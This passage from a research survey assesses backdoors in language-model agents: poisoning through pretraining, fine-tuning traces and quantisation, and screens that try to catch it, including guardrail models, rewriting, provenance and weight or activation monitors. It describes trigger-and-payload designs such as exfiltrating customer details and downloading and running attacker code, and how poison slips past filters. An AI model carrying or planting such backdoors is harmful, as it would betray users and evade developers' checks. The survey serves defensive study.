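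Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause for these increases. They note that *Sleeper Agents* reported a similar slight rise and suggested it might be noise or might reflect a more capable model. Greater capability is a poor explanation for the 30-billion-parameter agent, because the number of benchmark tasks it solved fell from 16 to 14 out of 300 during reinforcement learning.

The backdoor may have survived reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning because the reinforcement stage changed the weights less, and not because of any difference between the methods. The simulated developer's peak learning rate in that stage was a hundredth of the rate used for clean fine-tuning, and there were 150 updates instead of 3,000, so the two stages probably changed the weights by very different amounts. A fair comparison would match the size of the change to the weights, or at least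 the gain in ordinary ability.

Zhan and colleagues also tested backdoors that the attacker had strengthened before release to withstand later training. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, the strengthened backdoor had a 74% attack success rate after clean supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% after each stage for the ordinary backdoor. In the 3- and 30-billion-parameter agents, the strengthened backdoor's final success rates were 22% and 36%. Reinforcement learning again changed little, so nearly all of the benefit of strengthening the backdoor came from helping it survive supervised fine-tuning.

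### A clean pipeline on a poisoned base model

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a developer's pipeline. The attacker can add poisoned documents to the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text taken largely from the web. The attacker cannot influence any later stage.

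Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three clean stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples of commands, general instructions and safe replies.
2. Direct preference optimisation used 9,369 pairs of replies, chosen to make the model safer in conversation.
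3. GRPO used 200 command-line tasks, with ten passes through them and 16 attempts per task, or about 32,000 attempts in all.

The main experiments were repeated with three random seeds. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the payload, a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The final agents answer each request with a single command, which makes them much simpler than the coding agents in the other studies.

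#### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first demonstrates the behaviour through an imitation conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. The second states in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might, that the payload goes with the trigger.

Poisoning with statements of the rule worked far better than poisoning with demonstrations of it. When the trigger was an ordinary string, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with statements, and on 3.2% with demonstrations. When the trigger was a rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

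Their proposed explanation is that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while stated rules teach something more like a belief about what a situation calls for. Clean training shows the model how to use a command line but never contradicts that belief. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The demonstrations used public conversation formats and deliberately left out the developer's, since an attacker would not know which one the developer would pick. The model may have tied the payload partly to those public formats. The documents that stated the rule also varied more in style than the demonstrations did.

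Backdoors implanted by fine-tuning also rely on demonstrations, but they don't share the weakness seen here. The attacker writes the demonstrations in a format the agent will use and trains on them directly, instead of scattering them through billions of tokens of other text.

#### One attempt and thirty-two

Most attack success rates reported for agents come from single attempts. Hu and colleagues' main figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the payload. They reason that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table gives both measures for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on poisoned data that stated the rule.

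| Trigger and measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, within 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, within 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

If each attempt at a prompt has an independent probability $p$ of producing the payload, the probability of at least one success in 32 attempts is:

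$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

If every prompt had a single-attempt rate of $p = 4\%$, about 73% of prompts would produce the payload within 32 independent attempts. One of the rare-string runs had a single-attempt rate of 4.0%, but only 20.0% of its prompts produced the payload within 32 attempts. Prompts therefore differed greatly. The backdoor worked fairly often on a minority of them and seldom or never on the rest, so an attacker who could only plant the trigger in unsuitable contexts would gain little from repetition.

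The single-attempt figures are the right ones to compare with other studies, and 50.9% is much less alarming than 92.7%. It is still a high rate for a backdoor planted before any of the developer's own training.

#### Ordinary and rare strings

The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, and it worked equally well on paths whether or not they appeared in the poisoned data.

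The ordinary string's advantage over the rare string may come partly from the test prompts. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set something up on a machine, and downloading and running a script is a natural response to such requests. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues removed download and installation requests, so the payload had nothing to do with the task. An agent could well be more likely to run an installation script when the user has just asked to install something.

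In the controls, the poisoned agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts on otherwise identical tasks without the rare string, and never on 300 ordinary command-line requests. But the controls did not include the same set-up requests with a different company's path, so some of the 92.7% might be false triggering by set-up requests in general.

#### What survival means here

Before supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-string trigger produced the payload within 32 attempts on 30.2% of prompts on average, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across seeds. Clean fine-tuning then raised the average to 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Once it learns to answer requests with commands, it can also act on the poisoned rule.

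Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, began with a working agent whose backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, and clean fine-tuning weakened it. The two results are compatible, since supervised fine-tuning may both weaken a backdoor and give the model the skills to carry it out, and for a base model the second effect can be much larger. The pretraining experiment can't show how much fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, because the model had no working backdoor at the start.

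The preference stage was a weak test because it used a small set of pairs about safe conversation, and there was little reason to expect these to change how the agent responds to a file path. The reinforcement stage is more informative, since it greatly improved the agents' accuracy on ordinary commands. It left the ordinary-string backdoor in the largest model intact but weakened some others. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, average single-attempt success with the ordinary string fell from 13.6% to 10.9%. In one rare-string run, it fell from 5.2% to 2.2%.

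#### Model size and dose

Larger models were more vulnerable at the 0.1% dose. After all three stages, the success rate within 32 attempts on the ordinary string was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. On the rare string, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

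Three model sizes are weak evidence for that forecast, and results varied widely between seeds. The 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the ordinary string. A set of single-seed runs with the rare string also doesn't fit the pattern. Each model in these runs trained on 50,000 poisoned documents, but the larger ones trained on more clean text.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success within 32 attempts, after all stages |
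|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The attack worked far better on the middle model than on either of the others. Its success there also exceeded the average for models of the same size at the 0.1% dose, which were trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains this, so the most likely reason is variation between training runs.

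At still lower doses, the backdoor nearly vanished. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload within 32 attempts on 1.4% of rare-string prompts, compared with 20.0% for the same seed at the 0.1% dose. The single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The agent never produced the payload on the same prompts without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor probably remained, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. With 250 documents, the number enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, none of the five configurations tested produced the payload.

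### Compression can activate a backdoor

Quantisation, like training, can change a model's weights before release. Developers often use it to compress a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. It stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a small number of values. Many slightly different sets of weights therefore round to the same compressed model. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves normally at full precision but has a backdoor once it is quantised.

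Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, built such backdoors into six tool-using models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the task, the payload was a call to the attacker's chosen tool, an attacker's marker inserted into an otherwise correct call, or a recommendation for a particular travel company. At full precision, none of the models produced the payload on any triggered test input. After compression, attack success ranged from 76% to 100% across all combinations of model and task.

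Those figures use whichever of three compression formats worked best for the attacker in each case, so a victim who chose another format might face a lower rate. The backdoor still needs its trigger after compression, although the false-trigger rate for the inserted marker reached 13%. Most of the compressed models performed ordinary tasks nearly as well as the originals, but the weakest results were 71% of the original score.

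An earlier method, designed for models that write text, had failed in this setting because the compressed model it produced had lost much of its ability to format tool calls. The model still responded to the trigger, but on ordinary requests it made about five calls where one was needed, so nobody would have kept using it.

The attack's success also depends on how the compression method rounds the model's weights. The attack reached 87% success with AWQ, a widely used method that Liu and Yan describe as rounding each weight independently. It failed completely with GPTQ, where the rounding of one weight depends on its neighbours.

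A developer's tests at full precision could miss this backdoor even if they included the trigger, because users will run a compressed model that differs slightly from the one tested. Liu and Yan recommend running the same checkpoint at full precision and in each compressed format, and treating any difference in behaviour as a warning. Fine-tuning the model before compressing it would change the weights, and some of them might then round to different values. It is an open question whether an ordinary amount of clean training would change enough of them to disable the backdoor.

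## Inspecting the training data

Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor, so developers have good reason to look for poisoned traces before they fine-tune. But in most published tests, automatic screening of individual traces caught very few of the poisoned ones.

### What a screen has to achieve

A data screen has to flag poisoned traces and spare clean ones, but security depends on how many poisoned traces are left. Suppose a dataset has $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean traces, and the screen flags a share $d$ of the poisoned ones and a share $f$ of the clean ones. If the developer deletes everything the screen flags, the remaining dataset contains:

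$$(1-d)\,n_p \ \text{poisoned traces} \quad \text{and} \quad (1-f)\,n_c \ \text{clean traces}$$

The screen prevents the backdoor only if the number of poisoned traces it misses, $(1-d)\,n_p$, is smaller than the number the attack needs. For the retail agent described earlier, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 100 almost always worked. If a supplier inserted 200, the screen would have to catch 80% of them to get down to 40. A screen that caught half would leave 100, which is almost always enough for the attack.

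An attacker who expects a screen can also submit more poisoned traces. A screen that catches half of them does little to prevent this, because the attacker needs to submit only 200 to have 100 left. If the screen catches 95%, the attacker needs 2,000, which is half the size of the clean retail dataset and much harder to hide.

False alarms also remove clean traces, which are expensive to collect, and they remove some kinds more than others. If a screen tends to flag conversations about payments, the finished agent will have had less practice with payments.

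### Why a harmful call can look legitimate

In one of the poisoned retail traces that Boisvert and colleagues built, a customer asks the agent to check the address on an account. The agent looks up the customer's record, which contains the trigger in an ordinary-looking field. The agent then calls a function that sends the customer's details to an outside server, and carries on with the customer's requests as usual.

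The call is correctly formed, and a real company might give its agent a function like this one, since businesses routinely connect agents to ticketing systems, logging services and other outside servers. The call is harmful because the customer's request doesn't require it and the server belongs to the attacker. Boisvert and colleagues argue that existing filters fail because they check inputs and outputs in isolation, while the harm depends on the user's goal and on what the agent has already done.

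Knowing the user's goal may not be enough to tell whether a tool call is malicious. Customers don't ask for their conversations to be logged for compliance, but a company may require it, and the fake tool in the environment-poisoning experiment appeared to do this kind of logging. A reviewer would also need to know the developer's rules, such as which servers the agent may contact. A list of approved servers would probably have exposed the retail payload, but it would not expose a shopping agent that has learned to prefer one brand, because that agent only uses functions it is supposed to use.

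### Four guardrail models

Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned datasets through four publicly available guardrail models, which classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of poisoned examples the guardrail model caught, and the second is the share of clean examples it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail model | Web, direct poisoning | Retail, direct poisoning | Web, environment poisoning | Retail, environment poisoning |
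|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

No model caught more than 7.8% of the traces that the researchers had poisoned directly. In five of the eight tests on this data, the guardrail flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 51.8% of the clean retail traces because they contained addresses and card details, which are a normal part of retail support.

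AprielGuard did much better on the environment-poisoned web data, where it caught 69.3% of the poisoned traces with no false alarms. Those pages contained an injection with explicit instructions for the agent, whereas the trigger in the directly poisoned pages was unrelated prose. This difference probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the retail injection was just as explicit and AprielGuard caught only 9.7% of those traces.

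Boisvert and colleagues say that the injected text "effectively jailbreaks" Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, since both caught even less of the environment-poisoned data than of the directly poisoned data. The evidence for this is thin because both models caught less than 1% of the directly poisoned data, which left almost no room for a decline.

#### How much poison is left

Suppose a developer has 4,000 clean retail traces and 200 directly poisoned ones, and deletes everything that AprielGuard flags. At a detection rate of 4.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, this removes about 9 poisoned traces and 252 clean ones. The remaining 191 poisoned traces are well above the 100 that sufficed, and their share of the data rises slightly, from 4.76% to 4.85%. Deleting 261 traces at random would have removed about 12 poisoned ones.

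The comparison with random deletion slightly understates the guardrail's usefulness. For the environment-poisoned data, Boisvert and colleagues counted a flag as a detection only if it fell on the correct turn of the conversation, but a developer who deletes whole traces would remove a poisoned trace whichever turn was flagged. If AprielGuard also raised false alarms in 6.3% of the poisoned traces, deletion would remove about 21 of them and leave 179, still more than enough for the attack to work.

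This matters more for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which often flagged a customer's card number and missed the injection a few turns later. By the researchers' count, filtering with it would leave 158 of the 200 environment-poisoned retail traces in the training data. If it flags some turn in about half of all traces, poisoned or not, deleting every trace with a flagged turn would leave closer to 100, but would also remove about half the clean data.

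For the environment-poisoned web data, AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate would leave about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned examples undetected. (The paper prints 372, which doesn't match its detection rate.) Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack because 225 was the smallest number that had any effect in their direct-poisoning experiments. However, they report only that success with 225 examples was above zero, and their next figure is 99.1% success with 454 examples, so it is uncertain how well an attack with 381 would work.

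Those thresholds also come from a different trigger. The web agent already obeyed the injection 41% of the time before fine-tuning, so the remaining examples would only need to strengthen an existing tendency. The researchers inferred the risk from the counts and did not fine-tune a model on the filtered data, which would settle the question.

### Comparing traces with one another

The calculations above assume that the developer deletes flagged traces without reading them. AprielGuard flagged about 861 poisoned web examples and no clean ones, so anyone who read a handful would find the same injected text in each and could search for it in the 381 poisoned examples it missed. In the retail example, only 9 of the 261 flagged traces are poisoned, so they would be harder to recognise, but finding one could still expose the rest.

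Attackers usually have to repeat a trigger and a payload many times, which can stand out across a dataset even when each trace looks normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two dataset-wide filters on a text backdoor with an unusual trigger word, and both caught every poisoned example. The first compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset and raised no false alarms. The second used a language model to look for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then remove everything that matched them, with 6% false alarms.

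Similar checks might work on agent traces. Two hundred calls to a server that appears nowhere else in the data would be easy to find by counting. A search for near-duplicates might also reveal an attack. Boisvert and colleagues made their poisoned web examples by altering copies of clean ones, and they left the originals in the dataset. The search would find these pairs, and the differences within each pair would be the trigger and the payload.

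The poisoned traces that Syros and colleagues used should be even easier to find, because each contains written reasoning that acknowledges the trigger. Neither team tested such checks. An attacker who expected them could vary the wording or leave out the matched examples, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

#### Reading a sample

Reading a few traces at random is a poor substitute for searching all of them. If 1% of the traces in a dataset are poisoned, a reader who opens 20 has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them, and would have to open about 300 for a 95% chance.

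*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that inspects training data to decide whether a customer of a fine-tuning service has uploaded a harmful dataset. The researchers tested it on eight attacks, including one backdoor that produced insecure code, and on five harmless datasets, with 20 audits of each. They chose attacks whose individual examples looked harmless enough to pass content moderation.

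When the agent could only read the training data, one example at a time, it detected 23.1% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a full set of tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and access to the models before and after fine-tuning, it detected 56.2%. Datasets with a small harmful portion hidden among harmless examples were especially hard to catch by reading alone.

These rates are imprecise. With 100 audits of harmless datasets, a 1% false-alarm rate is a single audit. None of the attacks involved tool calls. Reading the training data also sometimes allowed the agent to work out a trigger and then test the model with it, whereas someone with only the model would have to guess the trigger.

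### Poison with less to find

Some filters look for text in a format that doesn't belong in the dataset. Hu and colleagues put poisoned demonstrations into pretraining data using public chat formats, which are unusual in web text and fairly easy to search for. They also used documents that stated the backdoor rule in prose. These documents had no chat formatting, and when the trigger was an ordinary file path, they contained no rare string either.

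Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves little for filters to detect, and that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison, but they do not report testing one. Their documents all tied the trigger to a download from one fixed address. A filter that counted addresses might detect this, although the installation commands for popular software also appear on thousands of pages.

Hu and colleagues' own results also suggest that a filter might not have to be nearly perfect. With the rare-string trigger, cutting the poisoned data tenfold, as a filter that catches 90% of it would, reduced the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded within 32 attempts from 20.0% to 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues did not test lower doses of the ordinary-string trigger, which was far more effective.

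*Phantom Transfer* gives stronger evidence that some poison can pass through filters. Draganov and colleagues built datasets that gave models a favourable attitude to a chosen person, country or religion, although the examples seemed unrelated to it. The filters that had caught all the ordinary trigger-word poison caught less than 6% of this poison, about the same as their false-alarm rates on clean data. Telling the filtering model exactly how the attack worked made little difference. The researchers also made versions in which the attitude appeared mainly after a trigger, and these passed the filters too.

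The same may not hold for a tool-call backdoor. The payload in that attack was an attitude, which a writer can convey without naming its object, but a model can hardly learn to contact a particular server from data that never mentions it. The attack also depended on the percentage of poisoned data, unlike most of the backdoors discussed earlier. All the data was poisoned in the main experiments, so a supplier of a few hundred traces could not have carried out the attack.

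#### Removing the harmful step

A developer might want to delete only the harmful step from a trace and keep the rest. Dixit (2026) tested this in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and datasets of about 1,000 artificial agent traces each. Some traces contained harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then measured how often the fine-tuned model leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario.

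| Training data | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Traces with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same traces with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Traces written to be harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful actions made essentially no difference. Dixit suggests that instructing a model to write traces with harmful actions affects the whole trace, perhaps by changing which tools the model calls or in what order. The model that writes the traces also seems to matter. Harmless traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to leaks in 11.0% of runs, compared with 15.5% for those from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

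The experiment used a single scenario prompt and measured general misbehaviour, with no trigger or fixed payload, so it doesn't show that a backdoor survives when a developer deletes the payload from every trace. Still, it gives developers a reason to discard a suspicious trace entirely, and perhaps everything else from the same source.

### Rewriting instead of filtering

Filtering requires deciding correctly whether each example is poisoned. Rewriting changes every example instead, in the hope of breaking the link between trigger and payload. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) gave a language model each training example along with three similar, harmless examples from a public dataset. They had the model rewrite the training example without any malicious content, then fine-tuned on the rewritten set.

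One study tested five backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. Rewriting the data with the help of harmless examples reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Three methods that rewrote the data without those examples reduced it only to between 40.2% and 42.9%.

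In a timing test on the largest model, rewriting increased the total time for preparing data, training and testing by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. When the researchers applied it to a separate clean dataset, it didn't lower average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks.

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that the harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. But the proof assumes that these examples shift the rewriting model towards harmless text, which is much of what needs to be proved, and it doesn't establish how large the benefit is. The measurements are better evidence, though attack success was still 44.6% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse, so some successful attacks may not have produced a useful harmful answer.

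Halloran and Bhatt did not test agents or tool calls, where rewriting would probably be harder. The rewriting model would have to preserve every function name, order number and file path exactly, or the agent would learn calls that fail. It might also keep the payload because the call looks legitimate, which is why guardrail models miss it. Length is also a problem, because the experiments limited each rewrite to 256 tokens, while Boisvert and colleagues trained their retail agent with contexts of up to 16,384.

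Paraphrasing also weakened the poison in *Phantom Transfer*. The average share of answers naming the attackers' target fell from 57% to 39% with GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% with GPT-4.1 mini. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which seems too dismissive, but most of the effect remained, since clean models scored close to zero.

### Data provenance

A developer who can't tell good traces from bad by reading them may still know where they came from. Data provenance is the record of where a dataset came from and what people and programs have done to it since. For agent traces, a useful record would include the supplier, the websites and tools involved, and the teacher model that produced the actions. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) warns that data generated by a model can carry over bias from that model's training data. Dixit's results suggest that the record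 should also include the teacher's instructions.

Such records are only useful if a buyer can trust them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely use cryptography to tie their claims about data and code to the model. They propose a checkpoint that verifies the evidence for these claims before a dataset or model enters training or deployment, and they describe its design and a plan for evaluating it.

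Other researchers try to prove which data went into a model without publishing the data. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, tie a trained model to datasets that an authority has signed, and save computation by not proving every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to prove which batches of data and which updates a training run used. The paper presents this as a complement to provenance records, which establish only which datasets were eligible.

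None of these methods determines whether the data is harmless. In environment poisoning, an honest developer uses an uncompromised teacher model to collect traces from a hostile page, so the record of where the data came from may be accurate even though the data is poisoned. If the developer later learns that a website was hostile, they can use the record to find and delete every trace that involved it, then train again from a clean checkpoint.

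### When only the finished model is available

Someone who downloads a finished model usually gets only the weights, so they have no traces to screen or rewrite. The reasoning that would expose Syros and colleagues' poisoned traces is in the attacker's dataset. If the publisher also releases a dataset, the recipient can inspect it, but without a proof like those above, they can't confirm that the publisher trained only on that dataset.

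The recipient can screen any data used for further fine-tuning, which may keep out a new backdoor but does not remove one already in the weights. Li and colleagues similarly found in experiments that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

Syros and colleagues call for more attention to model provenance, but a proof of provenance would have to cover every stage of training. Even if a publisher proved that the last round of fine-tuning used only clean traces, the model could still have a backdoor from its base weights.

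## Inspecting the model's weights, activations and behaviour

Someone who has only the finished model can still examine its weights, its behaviour and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. A method called Watch the Weights uses the weights and activations, and it detected nearly all triggers in most of the backdoored chatbots its developers tested. On tool-using agents, it flagged every triggered task but also almost every ordinary one.

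### How Watch the Weights works

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for what fine-tuning added to a model, without seeing any of the fine-tuning data. They need the fine-tuned weights and the weights from before fine-tuning. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ acts on an activation $a$. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the change that fine-tuning made to the output:

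$$W_{\text{post}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W\,a$$

The matrix $\Delta W$ has millions of entries, so they break it into simpler pieces by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

When the input points along $v_i$, each piece makes the layer add a vector along $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The pieces with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the main directions of change. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a trigger, one of these directions may correspond to that reaction. Zhong and Raghunathan show that training a matrix on a single fixed input changes it by exactly one such piece. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so their result suggests, but doesn't prove, that a trigger reaction would appear as one direction.

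The method keeps the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ from each of two matrices per layer and ignores the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It then runs the model on a large set of ordinary inputs, called the calibration data, and measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The lowest and highest values for each direction become its normal range. The method flags a new input if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range.

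For example, a direction's similarity might stay between −0.08 and 0.11 across all the calibration data. A prompt that pushes it to 0.35 at a single token would raise an alarm.

The method therefore works mainly as a monitor while the model is in use, flagging inputs that contain the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also use the directions to audit models beforehand, by reading the ordinary conversations that score highest and lowest on each direction. They noticed that Qwen 2.5 had many directions related to emoji, and the model did use emoji more often than two others. But they point out that such an audit can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

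### What the calibration data has to do

There is a simple limit on false alarms. Suppose the calibration inputs and one new ordinary input, $n$ in total, all come from the same source. The new input is as likely as any other to have the lowest value on a given direction, so the chance of this is $1/n$, and the same goes for the highest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most:

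$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

Zhong and Raghunathan used about 50,000 chat conversations, roughly 45,000 for calibration and the rest to measure false alarms. With that much calibration data, the limit on the false alarm rate is about 5%, or 10% counting the separate ranges they keep for the user's tokens and the model's. The measured rates were much lower, at 0.2% to 0.7%, probably because an unusual input tends to be extreme on many directions at once.

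The calibration data must also lack the trigger, or the trigger's effect becomes part of the normal range. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor set-ups in chatbots that obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present. They report detection rates of 93% to 100% for all but one set-up. Any of three words triggered that backdoor, and two of them were common in the calibration conversations. The method flagged 27.3% of the triggered prompts, and 66.7% when it also analysed the model's reply.

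The paper attributes the weak result to the common words in the trigger, but its follow-up only partly supports this. When the backdoor was retrained with three rare words, the method flagged 52.5% of prompts and 69.7% of completed replies, and the second figure had barely changed. The retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable. The method did much better on other models with rare trigger words. Common triggers could be a serious problem for agents, since a city name or a few ordinary words from the user's field would probably appear in any realistic calibration set.

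The choice of ordinary data can also change how well a detector appears to work. BEAT, a rival method, checks whether adding a suspect input to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. Its developers measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. When Zhong and Raghunathan used their own broader mix of conversations and allowed a 2% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts across five models.

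### Watch the Weights on tool-using agents

Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights on their backdoored customer-service and web-browsing agents.

| Test | Calibration data | Triggered inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (Zhong and Raghunathan) | About 50,000 chat conversations | 66.7% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Customer service (Boisvert and colleagues) | 1,000 clean fine-tuning examples | 100% | 97% |
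| Web browsing (Boisvert and colleagues) | 10,000 web traces | 100% | 100% |

The perfect detection rates mean very little here, because a program that flagged everything would achieve them too. An alarm on the customer-service agent multiplies the odds that a trigger is present by only 1.03. In the chatbot tests, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an alarm multiplies those odds by about 250. Even then, if one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, there would be about 40 false alarms for every real one.

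Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. The customer-service examples were mostly general function calls, so ordinary airline conversations looked abnormal. There were also too few examples. If the researchers monitored about 1,000 directions, as the original settings imply, then with 1,000 examples the limit on the false-alarm rate is above 100% and therefore meaningless.

Sample size can't explain the web result, because with 10,000 traces the limit would be well under 100% if the calibration and test data came from the same source. The traces came from the same simulated websites as the test, but a different project had collected them, and they must have differed in some way that mattered. Length may also have contributed, since one unusual token is enough to flag an input and an agent's context can run to thousands of tokens.

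These results don't rule out that tool-call backdoors leave a usable mark on the weights. Boisvert and colleagues report only whether each task fell outside the normal range, not how far. If triggered tasks fell much further outside it than ordinary ones, a looser threshold might separate them. A company that already runs an agent could also calibrate on tens of thousands of its own traces, but someone trying a new download usually has no such collection.

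#### Which weights to subtract

Finding a backdoor by comparing weights requires a clean checkpoint from before the attack. If a developer downloads a poisoned checkpoint, fine-tunes it on clean data and subtracts the downloaded weights from the result, the difference mainly shows the developer's own training, because the backdoor was in both sets of weights. No clean checkpoint exists if the backdoor was planted during pretraining.

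Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the original weights. Across five backdoored models, this caught 100% of triggered replies in two, about 45% in two and 7% in one, with false-alarm rates near 10%. They acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the subtraction by reordering the model's internal dimensions, which would preserve its behaviour but leave its matrices out of line with the original ones. A defender could notice this because the difference between the two sets of weights would be suspiciously large.

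### Activation probes

A probe is a simple test on a model's activations, often a direction along which to measure them. The most direct way to build one is to compare activations with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. Even a few triggered examples may not be enough. On one backdoored chatbot, Zhong and Raghunathan used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. It separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10.

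*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), built probes from contrasting sentences instead of triggered examples. Zhong and Raghunathan followed this approach, and one of their probes was the difference in activations between a request for cheerful words and a request for abusive ones. Their probes could separate harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Zhong and Raghunathan used a different model and their own sentence pairs, so this doesn't refute the Anthropic result, but it suggests that such probes don't automatically transfer to other backdoors.

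*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt moves the model's internal representation towards those of harmless prompts. This could explain the failure, because a probe for harmful requests would then give a lower reading when the backdoor is active. With a tool-call backdoor, the request is usually harmless to begin with, so this kind of probe would measure the wrong property.

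#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose backdoor made them continue English text in French or German. The features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working. Switching off certain other features did suppress the change of language.

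The researchers knew their triggers and could search for features that responded to them, but a defender would be looking for something extremely rare. Zhong and Raghunathan cite AxBench, a benchmark in which sparse autoencoders had to detect a given concept in text. The autoencoders' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.239 when 1% did.

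### The Jacobian lens

Huang and colleagues looked inside tool-calling agents with the Jacobian lens, a method introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026. It estimates which words a model's activations are pushing it towards before the last layer has produced an output. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is a matrix that describes how a small change in $h_\ell$ would change the final layer's activation. Averaging it over many positions and prompts gives $\bar{J}_\ell$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, then gives:

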